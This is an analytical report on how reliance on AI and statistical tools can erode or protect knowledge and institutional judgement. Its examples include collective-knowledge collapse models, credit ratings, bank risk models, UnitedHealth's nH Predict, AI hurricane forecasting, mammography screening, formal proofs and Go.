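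Sharing knowledge more widely helps, but the threshold for the precision of the AI's advice rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. If the elasticity is 5 and the community is already large, making it ten times larger raises the threshold by only about 0.9. AI may itself help people share general knowledge, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that very accurate advice still drives this knowledge towards zero unless sharing improves fast enough as the AI gets more accurate.

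They give medicine as a field where effort may fall less in response to AI, because doctors must complete a minimum number of years of training however good the AI is. Their model therefore suggests that doctors' shared knowledge is more likely to decline than to collapse. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) makes the same point about professions with mandatory training. It adds that the model implies a policy of suspending such AI until general knowledge recovers and then capping its accuracy.

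The analysis is purely theoretical, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that some public sources of knowledge are already shrinking. Programmers have become less active on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow since they began asking AI instead. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This evidence supports the claim that AI can reduce contributions to shared knowledge. It does not show how much valuable knowledge was lost, since many of the missing questions may have been routine, or whether people's effort responds to AI strongly enough to cause a collapse.

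### An AI that learns from beliefs it has shaped

In the collapse model, the AI's accuracy does not depend on what people believe. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that gives people answers and then learns from their beliefs. Each person starts with an independent estimate of some quantity. In every round, she adopts a weighted average of the AI's answer and the beliefs of the people she listens to. The AI updates at the same time:

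new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

When ρ is close to 1, the AI updates slowly. Nobody gets new evidence after the start, so the best possible result is for everyone to end up at the simple average of the original estimates.

Even without AI, a divided community misses that target. Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is 50 times as likely to be linked to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. Members of the majority have more contacts, so their original estimates get about 80% of the influence instead of 67%. An AI that gave the minority's beliefs more weight in training might correct this, but one that gave the majority more than 80% of the weight would always make it worse.

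The right weights depend on how divided the community is and how much each group relies on the AI, and its developers may not know either. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that a range of weights improves beliefs across all the conditions they consider if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially no choice of weights does if it updates too fast. A slow AI keeps repeating what it learned from people's original, independent estimates, while a fast one replaces that information with beliefs it has already influenced.

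The advantage of slow updating depends on the assumption that no new evidence arrives. In a changing world, an AI that updates slowly would repeat outdated beliefs. Evidence not influenced by the AI helps at any speed of updating, as it does with retrained risk scores.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also compare a single AI for all topics with specialised ones, each trained only on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic. Specialised AIs always do better than having no AI, and replacing them with a single AI worsens beliefs about at least one topic. The result depends on assuming that each specialised AI learns from the right people and that those people use it more than others do.

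### Objections to the collapse model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the collapse model is the same kind of person, who lives for one period and learns only to improve her own decisions. In real communities, generations overlap, and some experienced people work mainly to preserve and correct what others know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped younger relatives survive after their own childbearing years. Better AI advice for novices would not remove such people's reasons to do this work.

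A few people like this could make a large difference. Suppose specialists add one unit of precision to general knowledge in each generation, about a twentieth of what the whole community's effort added before AI. The share of decisions with both estimates right would then rise from 52% to 90% in the last row of the table. An extension by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar supports Robbins on this point. They show that any steady supply of general knowledge that does not depend on people's effort keeps the stock of knowledge above zero, although more accurate AI still reduces it.

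The weakness in this objection is that specialists begin as novices. Robbins, like Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, cites Enrique Ide's research on how automating entry-level tasks makes it harder for experts to pass on what they know. Senior doctors may keep general knowledge alive for one generation, then retire with no one able to replace them. Robbins proposes creating jobs in which experienced practitioners audit and correct AI output, but these jobs also require a supply of people with decades of practice.

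People also learn out of curiosity, to earn the respect of colleagues, or to pass an exam. The model leaves out these motives, which would keep effort from falling to almost nothing. But they protect shared knowledge only if people share what they learn. A curious programmer who works out a problem with an AI in private may learn a lot without adding anything to Stack Overflow.

Another objection is that AI can discover general knowledge itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar accept that it does so where a machine can check the answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal mathematical proofs. In their model, these discoveries have the same effect as Robbins's specialists. If AI supplied enough general knowledge, people could stop learning and still make good decisions. Acemoglu and his coauthors think this is less likely where checking is slow or expensive, as it often is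 in medicine.

Even if AI supplied all the general knowledge that decisions require, a hospital might still be unable to check the AI. In the model, knowledge has value only through the decisions it improves. By that standard, a hospital would do well if its AI discovered new treatments and prescribed them correctly, even if none of its doctors could tell when the AI had started to make mistakes.

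## How do institutions become unable to judge or drop the system?

If a hospital's doctors can no longer catch a system's mistakes, the hospital could still hire outsiders who can, or stop using the system. But under institutional capture, an organisation's rules, incentives or data depend so much on a system that the organisation can no longer judge or drop it. Capture can happen in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same institution.

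| Route | What happens | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction becomes a target | Managers reward results that match the forecast | Noticing that the forecast was wrong |
| Overriding carries a penalty | Staff who disagree with the system risk their jobs | Learning where staff disagree, and why |
| Rules refer to the system | A law, contract or policy names its output | Dropping it without rewriting the rule |
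| The vendor holds the data | Outsiders cannot see the records or the formula | Testing it or building a rival |
| Staff or methods disappear | The institution stops paying for alternatives | Checking it or working without it |

None of these routes makes capture certain. The rule for allocating donor livers in the United States requires the use of the MELD score, but the authorities have still revised the score because its formula is public and researchers outside the transplant network can test it. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade of automation were in a worse position because their firm had no other method ready when the system was no longer available.

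Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for a form of the vendor route in which an organisation hands judgement to a commercial AI model whose limits depend on the vendor's training. The organisation can write instructions and its staff can choose their questions, but neither can change that training. Park compared versions of one model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Some of that rigidity is useful, because it also blocks harmful advice. But a vendor can alter the training later, and the validation record may then describe a model the organisation no longer has.

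Institutional capture can occur without anyone seeking to gain from it, unlike regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler analysed in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, as when an established trade obtains a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out. In institutional capture, a hospital can come to depend on a free, public formula through a series of sensible decisions to save time, and limits on lobbying would not help it. The two kinds of capture can occur together if a vendor profits from an institution's dependence and lobbies to preserve it.

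### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. For example, at various times between 1973 and 1980, the Bank tried to restrain credit by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that companies could sell directly to other investors. The companies still got their money, but the loans no longer appeared in the figures the Bank was watching. When the Bank abolished the penalty in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped.

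Robert Lucas made the related argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relationship in past data may not hold under a new policy, because it may depend on what people expected under the old one. His examples include the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches workers' expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. If workers expect 2% inflation and the government produces 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. Once workers expect 4%, unemployment returns to 6%, but inflation is still 4%.

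A validation record can fail because people change their behaviour to satisfy a measure, as the banks did, or because they learn what to expect, as Lucas's workers did. If an insurer pays for longer nursing-home stays when patients have poor mobility, homes have a reason to record worse mobility. If families learn that the insurer rarely pays for more than 17 days, some will choose a different kind of care, and the tool will then assess different patients from those it was trained on.

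How much damage this does depends on how easily people can change the measure without changing what it is meant to measure. Blood tests are harder to manipulate than opinions about mobility, but MELD scores can still be manipulated. In 2012 a scandal broke in Germany over doctors in Göttingen who had reported dialysis that their patients never received, which raised the patients' scores and moved them up the waiting list for livers.

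### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are the closest precedent for an advisory system whose authority grew by regulation. John Moody began publishing grades for railway bonds in 1909. Investors who bought his manual were free to ignore the grades. In 1931 the American bank regulator let banks keep highly rated bonds on their books at cost but made them write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 it barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the manuals, even if a bank distrusted the rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers must hold to the grades of a few "nationally recognized" agencies. Later rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds also referred to ratings.

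In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy asked why rating agencies prospered although their ratings often added little to what market prices had already shown. He argued that agencies sell "regulatory licenses". A company pays for a high rating, even an uninformative one, because regulated investors are then allowed to buy its bonds. An agency that was often wrong would lose customers if its ratings were only advice, but bad forecasts do it much less harm once regulation requires a rating.

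In a later paper, Partnoy also criticised the ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage loans and bonds. He thought CDOs existed only because bankers could exploit the agencies' mistakes. In *Partnoy on Rating Agencies* (2006), the finance professor J. R. Varma agreed that regulators should stop using ratings but rejected this explanation of CDOs. He expected competition between the two largest agencies to improve their CDO models, making the exploitation "a passing phase in a maturing market", but the CDO market collapsed within two years.

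There is good evidence that a regulatory licence gives ratings value beyond the information they contain. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan studied Dominion, a Canadian agency whose ratings the SEC approved for regulatory use in 2003. Investors could already read these ratings, so the approval mainly changed what they were allowed to do with them. Afterwards, borrowing costs fell for companies that Dominion rated more highly than other agencies did. A rating one step better meant an interest rate about 0.39 percentage points lower.

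### When an agency stops looking

In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2010; journal version 2013), Opp, Opp and Harris model a rating agency that earns fees from bond issuers and must spend money to find out which bonds are good. In their model, if regulation favours highly rated bonds strongly enough, the agency stops investigating and sells inflated ratings.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose 100 issuers each want to raise $100. Half the bonds are good and worth $102 each to investors, and half are bad and worth $96 each. The agency can tell them apart by spending 50 cents on each bond. A high rating also saves regulated investors some money, because they can hold less capital against the bond. The agency charges issuers everything they gain from the sale.

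| What a high rating saves the investor | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it rates every bond highly |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | −$100 |
| $2 | $150 | $100 |
| $3 | $200 | $200 |
| $4 | $250 | $300 |

With no regulatory saving, the agency makes money only by finding the good bonds. When the saving exceeds $3, it earns more by giving every bond a high rating without examining any of them. The investors in this example know that the average bond is worth $99, but they pay $103 for it when the rating saves them $4, so nobody has a reason to complain to the agency. The rating no longer measures risk, and the regulator is the only one relying on it to do so.

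If investigating a bond costs $1 instead of 50 cents, the threshold falls to $2, so an agency would stop investigating complicated securities sooner. In the journal version, Opp and colleagues find that smaller regulatory advantages can make ratings more or less informative, but always increase the number of highly rated securities.

### What went wrong before 2008?

The ratings of mortgage securities failed badly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA, its top grade, between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

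One of several alternatives to Partnoy's explanation is that issuers choose and pay the agency, so a strict agency loses business. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie tested this in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), using a period in the 1970s when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Payment by issuers can therefore raise ratings without any change in regulation.

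Another possibility is honest error. Calomiris, in *The Debasement of Ratings*, distinguishes inflated ratings, which agencies deliberately set too high, from low-quality ratings, which rest on flawed measures of risk. An agency that learned about mortgage defaults while house prices were rising could make large mistakes in good faith. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs and found signs of something more deliberate. A leading agency often awarded AAA to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

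These findings don't settle how much of the inflation came from regulation and how much from issuers paying for ratings, since both give an agency a reason to be generous. Neither fully explains it, because companies also paid for ratings on their ordinary bonds, under the same kinds of rules, and those ratings held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and harder to analyse, and a handful of banks brought the agencies most of that business. Regulation probably did the most harm where ratings were also hardest to check.

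Each explanation also implies a different remedy. As *Ratings Reform* (2011) sets out, people who blame conflicts of interest want to make agencies liable for bad ratings or stop issuers from choosing their agency. People who blame regulatory licences want to take ratings out of the rules. Congress ordered federal agencies to do so in 2010, but a regulator that removes ratings needs something to replace them. When American insurance regulators stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities, they hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses, so they still relied on an outside supplier of risk estimates.

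### Bank risk models

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they were required to hold against trading losses. The calculation was based on value-at-risk. A bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.

The economist Jón Daníelsson criticised this use of risk models in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), arguing that a forecast of market risk changes what traders do. Suppose a bank holds $430 million of shares that typically move by 1% a day. If price changes follow a bell curve, its value-at-risk is about $10 million. If the bank may not exceed that figure and volatility doubles, it has to sell half of its shares. When many banks use similar models, they all sell at once, prices fall further, measured volatility rises again,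 and the banks have to sell more. The data used to test the models came mostly from calmer periods, when banks acted for different reasons and could trade with one another.

Daníelsson proposed, as a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when used for regulation. He also showed that a bank could game the value-at-risk measure by selling options that lose money only on days when its losses already exceed the value-at-risk figure. The bank would collect income from the options and the figure would stay the same, but its worst losses would grow. A supervisor who counted how often losses exceeded the figure would not notice, because the count would not change.

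His corollary is a warning about incentives and crises, and it does not prove that every model fails. Regulators checked value-at-risk against actual losses and raised the capital requirements of banks whose losses exceeded it too often. That check can detect a model that is wrong on ordinary days, but it provides only weak evidence about how a model will perform in a crisis, which may occur once in a decade and which the banks' common reliance on such models may make worse.

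### nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. Its largest insurer, UnitedHealth, has a subsidiary called naviHealth that manages care after a hospital stay. Since July 2019, naviHealth has used a tool called nH Predict for UnitedHealthcare members in nursing homes. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much help she will need after discharge and how likely she is to return to hospital. It bases these estimates on a database of about six million past patients, according to the former insurance executive Wendell Potter in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

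Estimates like these can help a family arrange home care before a patient is discharged, but naviHealth's use of them to set targets for its staff is controversial. *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) summarises an investigation by the medical news outlet STAT, which found that naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's awards entry, *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), adds that the 1% target was an overall one and that employees who did not keep to the predictions risked dismissal.

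If these reports are accurate, two routes to capture operated together: the prediction was a target, and departing from it carried a penalty. The target would also have spoiled the evidence of the tool's accuracy. Suppose the tool predicts an average stay of 17 days for 1,000 patients who need 20. Without a target, the records would show an average error of three days. If staff meet the 1% target, the average stay is at most 17.17 days, and the error almost disappears. The tool would then look accurate for the same reason as a harmful self-fulfilling model in medicine, and retraining it on the new stays would seem to confirm that patients need 17 days.

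UnitedHealth disputes this account of how the tool worked. In its memorandum, the company says that only physicians, called medical directors, can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care or refer a case to a medical director but cannot deny care.

Even on this account, the tool has some influence. The memorandum acknowledges that coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore be reviewed earlier, and each review could end coverage. The coordinator has the final say over the dates, but a coordinator with a 1% target would have had a strong reason to choose the predicted date.

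### A 90% error rate?

Potter traces critics' common claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time to a lawsuit. It alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 100,000 patients received denials, about 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won, and nobody would have reconsidered the other 99,800 cases. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to the tool's overall error rate. The predicted length of stay may also have been right even when a denial was reversed, because a reversal means only that someone reached a different decision about coverage, perhaps with new medical evidence.

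This is a problem of selective labels, like the bank's missing data on refused borrowers. A low appeal rate is no evidence that the remaining denials were right either. Potter also reports that in 2023, all Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and the insurers or outside reviewers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Appeals therefore reversed about one in ten denials, but the error rate among the rest is unknown.

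A second common argument relies on the rise in denials, which shows that the insurer became stricter but not how much of the change came from the tool. CEPR's *Senate Report Shows How Medicare Advantage Giants Lie to Seniors* takes its figures from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed the introduction of nH Predict, but also the arrival of naviHealth's staff, rules and targets. The figures also cover more than nursing homes. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and its medical directors never relied on it to refuse requests made in advance.

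The insurer also had a financial reason to be strict. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that documents it had obtained indicated that insurers looked for ways to deny a growing share of this expensive care. An insurer that saves money on every shortened stay may keep a tool for the savings, not because it cannot do without the tool. Institutional capture better describes what may have happened to the coordinators and physicians, whose judgement the company needed to find out that the predictions were wrong.

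### The lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

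The March *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents on the tool's goals and design, whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgement, staff incentives, and the work of the company's AI review board. The company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because the court did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that the tool made the decisions, without anyone outside the company learning whether its predictions were any good.

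The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies liability and opposes treating the case as a class action.

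### Is human discretion any better?

People who defend statistical systems can reply that institutions bent human judgement to their own interests long before they had algorithms. The examples here partly support them. The Senate subcommittee found that insurers denied requests for care in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals at far higher rates than requests for other kinds of treatment. UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict for those requests. If that is right, people produced its denials without the tool. At the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, following the main model would have led to fewer AAA grades than the agency issued.

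A fixed model is also easier to audit in some ways. An auditor can run it twice on the same patient, or change the patient's age and see how the prediction changes. These tests don't work on a doctor, who may remember the patient or give a different answer on a different day. Griffin and Tang could measure how generous the agency's ratings were only because there was a model to compare them with. If the agency had relied entirely on its analysts' opinions, nobody could have determined how far they had departed from its standards.

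But these advantages depend on access to the model, and the company that owns nH Predict does not have to reveal its formula, even to people who are suing over it. Publishing a model helps auditors, but it also helps anyone who wants to game it. Before 2008, rating agencies shared their models with the banks that assembled mortgage securities, and the banks could design each security to barely qualify for the grade they wanted. Publication is safest where the inputs are hard to fake and an independent party can verify them.

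Rerunning a model also shows only what it predicts. To check whether the prediction is right, an auditor needs outcomes that the model did not determine. Coordinators produce some by accident when they disagree about when patients should go home, as loan officers do when they ignore a bank's score. A 1% target removes most of the coordinators' disagreements. Those disagreements are useful even if every coordinator is as biased as the tool, as long as the coordinators' biases differ from one another.

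The case for a fixed model is therefore strongest when, like MELD, it has a public formula, inputs that come mostly from laboratories, and users who do not profit from a particular score. An insurer's secret estimate of how soon it can stop paying has none of these advantages. If the insurer's own reviewers replaced the tool, the insurer would still benefit from short stays, but it could no longer present its preferred length of stay as a neutral prediction.

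## When does authority leave knowledge intact or increase it?

In some fields, giving a system authority does little damage to its accuracy, the evidence for it or human expertise. Each of these fields has some condition that prevents the damage, though the condition rarely protects all three. For example, a weather agency cannot move a hurricane to match its forecast, whereas an insurer can shorten a nursing-home stay to match a prediction.

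### Forecasts that cannot move the weather

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blends of models that guide its forecasts of a storm's track and strength, according to eNCA's AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On storms from 2023 and 2024, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) equates with about a decade of ordinary progress. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that on live storms up to 6 September 2026, the model beat the NHC's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days and was about as accurate as the NHC on strength.

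Boeken and colleagues call a quantity forecast-invariant if its probability does not depend on the forecast. A hurricane's track is forecast-invariant, so the feedback strength b is zero however much authority the model has. Evacuating a city does not change where the storm goes, and forecasters can still measure their error in miles. The number of deaths is not forecast-invariant, because a forecast of 500 deaths may prompt an evacuation that prevents most of them. Even the weather depends on forecasts over decades, because, as Perdomo notes, climate forecasts shape policies that affect it.

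The NHC also sees the outcome for every storm, whatever it predicted. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe how it compares its forecasts after each season with the "best track", a reconstruction of where each storm went and how strong it was. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average track error was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Because some seasons are harder than others, the NHC also calculates

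skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) compares its official forecasts with a simple baseline model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. At 48 hours the official forecasts had a skill of 72%, which means their errors were 28% as large as the baseline's. When storms are harder to predict, the baseline's errors usually grow too, so the NHC can distinguish a difficult season from a decline in its forecasting. A hospital that made the same comparison for a risk score would have to test its baseline on outcomes that treatment had already changed.

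Good records also let people settle arguments. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. His agency's figures for 2025 partly contradict him. DeepMind's model was slightly better in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours and also excelled in the eastern Pacific from two to five days. Anyone can check Hogsett's claim against a table of errors, whereas specialists have argued for years about whether MELD has become less accurate.

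### What the AI models still depend on

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Powering the AI weather revolution*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes the centre's own reanalysis, ERA5, as the default training data for most of the leading models. In *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) add that physics-based models also generally supply the starting conditions for each AI forecast and the data for evaluating it. They conclude that AI forecasting would deteriorate if physics-based modelling did.

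A 2026 upgrade to ECMWF's physics-based model showed how closely AI forecasting models depend on it. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports a two-month test of the new version. The physics-based model's own forecasts improved, but five AI models that started from its estimate of current conditions gained nothing overall, and three of them got worse. Developers had fine-tuned those three on output from earlier versions, which made them more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in that output. Authority played no part in this distribution shift. ECMWF found the problem before the upgrade went live because it ran both kinds of model and scored them side by side. It then fine-tuned the next version of its own AI model partly on data from the upgraded system.

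An agency that stopped funding its physics-based model because the AI did better would lose that protection. It would be using the AI's record to justify removing something that record depended on. AI models may come to depend less on physics-based ones. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes an experimental ECMWF model that learned directly from observations and reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day. But the model underestimated hurricane strength, and ECMWF still intends to rely on conventional reanalyses for training data.

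*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that scoring AI models against the same reanalysis they learned from gives them an unfair advantage. Beucler and colleagues also cite evidence that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather, which is absent from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports a test on 178 tropical cyclones in which the two AI models in operational use had a larger advantage over ECMWF's physics-based forecasts near cyclones than across the globe. This result is compatible with the evidence on record-breaking weather, since most severe cyclones break no records.

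Human forecasters also still contribute. Computer models' forecasts can change sharply from one run to the next, which makes it hard to plan an evacuation. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. In 2025 the NHC's forecasters were also better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly.

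However, those forecasters now prepare the official forecast with AI guidance, so the annual scores measure forecasters and models together and cannot show whether the forecasters are losing skill. In weather forecasting, a system's accuracy and the evidence for it are therefore much better protected than human expertise.

### Cancers that come to light anyway

Breast screening has no record as complete as the NHC's, but some of the cancers it misses turn up later. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read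 it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They were the trial's main outcome and are a good check because they come to light whatever the AI's score was. The researchers wanted to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the researchers' standard, but chance could easily explain the reduction.

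The difference in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so the comparison group probably still had dozens of undetected ones. Finding these early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. This is a form of selective labels, since a slow-growing cancer can go unrecorded unless screening finds it.

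Gommers and colleagues did not report how well the radiologists could read mammograms without AI afterwards. Lund University says AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, so a radiologist who used to do 10,000 readings a year would do 5,600 for the same number of women. It is unknown whether that is enough practice, although doctors in the Japanese colonoscopy study kept their unaided detection rates over three years. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Interval cancers will still show whether screening is getting worse, but once every region uses AI, there will be no comparison group to show whether AI is the cause.

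### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has the strongest independent check. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, however the proof was found. An AI that produced 99 faulty proofs for every sound one would still be useful, because the checker would reject the faulty ones. Mathematicians don't need a validation record for the AI because they give authority to the checker, and accepting a theorem doesn't affect whether it is true.

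People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. The formal statement should be that, for every number n, there is such a pair above n. If the author leaves out "above n", the pair 3 and 5 is enough to prove the statement, and the checker will correctly accept a one-line proof. Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula can hold in cases that a mathematician would have excluded.

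Catching such mistakes takes knowledge of the subject, but usually much less than finding the proof or following thousands of lines of it. A mathematician can read the statement and its definitions and leave the rest to the machine. The check doesn't preserve understanding, because a community could accumulate correct theorems that none of its members could explain. Such checks are also hard to extend beyond mathematics and software. For example, a hospital cannot write down "the right treatment for this patient" precisely enough for a program to verify it.

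### What Go players learned

People can also learn from a system that outperforms them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unseen moves, and these became associated with better decisions.

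Because this study measures improvement against a program's choices, some of the improvement may be imitation, though that is still learning if players can produce the moves on their own. Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the improvement was most pronounced early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest. Players can also memorise a program's choices most easily at that stage, so the early improvement is weaker evidence that they gained a deeper understanding.

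Superhuman programs have weaknesses that people can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. It took another program to find the flaw, but human experts who had kept their skill could understand the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

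Professional Go players, unlike most workers, study with programs and then compete without them. They get regular unaided practice, have a strong reason to learn, and soon find out whether they have improved. The program strongly influences their training but has no authority over their moves in a match. Medical studies of "upskilling" often don't separate training with a tool from performance without it. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski et al., 2026) cites research in which radiology residents who used an AI tool made fewer errors in scoring chest X-rays and agreed with each other 22% more. These gains were measured while the residents were using the tool, so they don't show what the residents had learned from it.

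### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026, Newsweek), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Oettl and colleagues similarly argue that calculators freed mathematicians from routine arithmetic to work on harder problems.

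This is a good argument against preserving every skill for its own sake. Practice takes time that doctors could spend on something more useful, and patients gain nothing from a skill that a safer technique has replaced. But Chehade's example works because surgeons acquired another way to handle complications. A skill still matters as long as it is the only check on a system or the only fallback when the system fails. By this standard, people can safely rely on calculators, because anyone who doubts one can use another, and the rules of arithmetic do not change.

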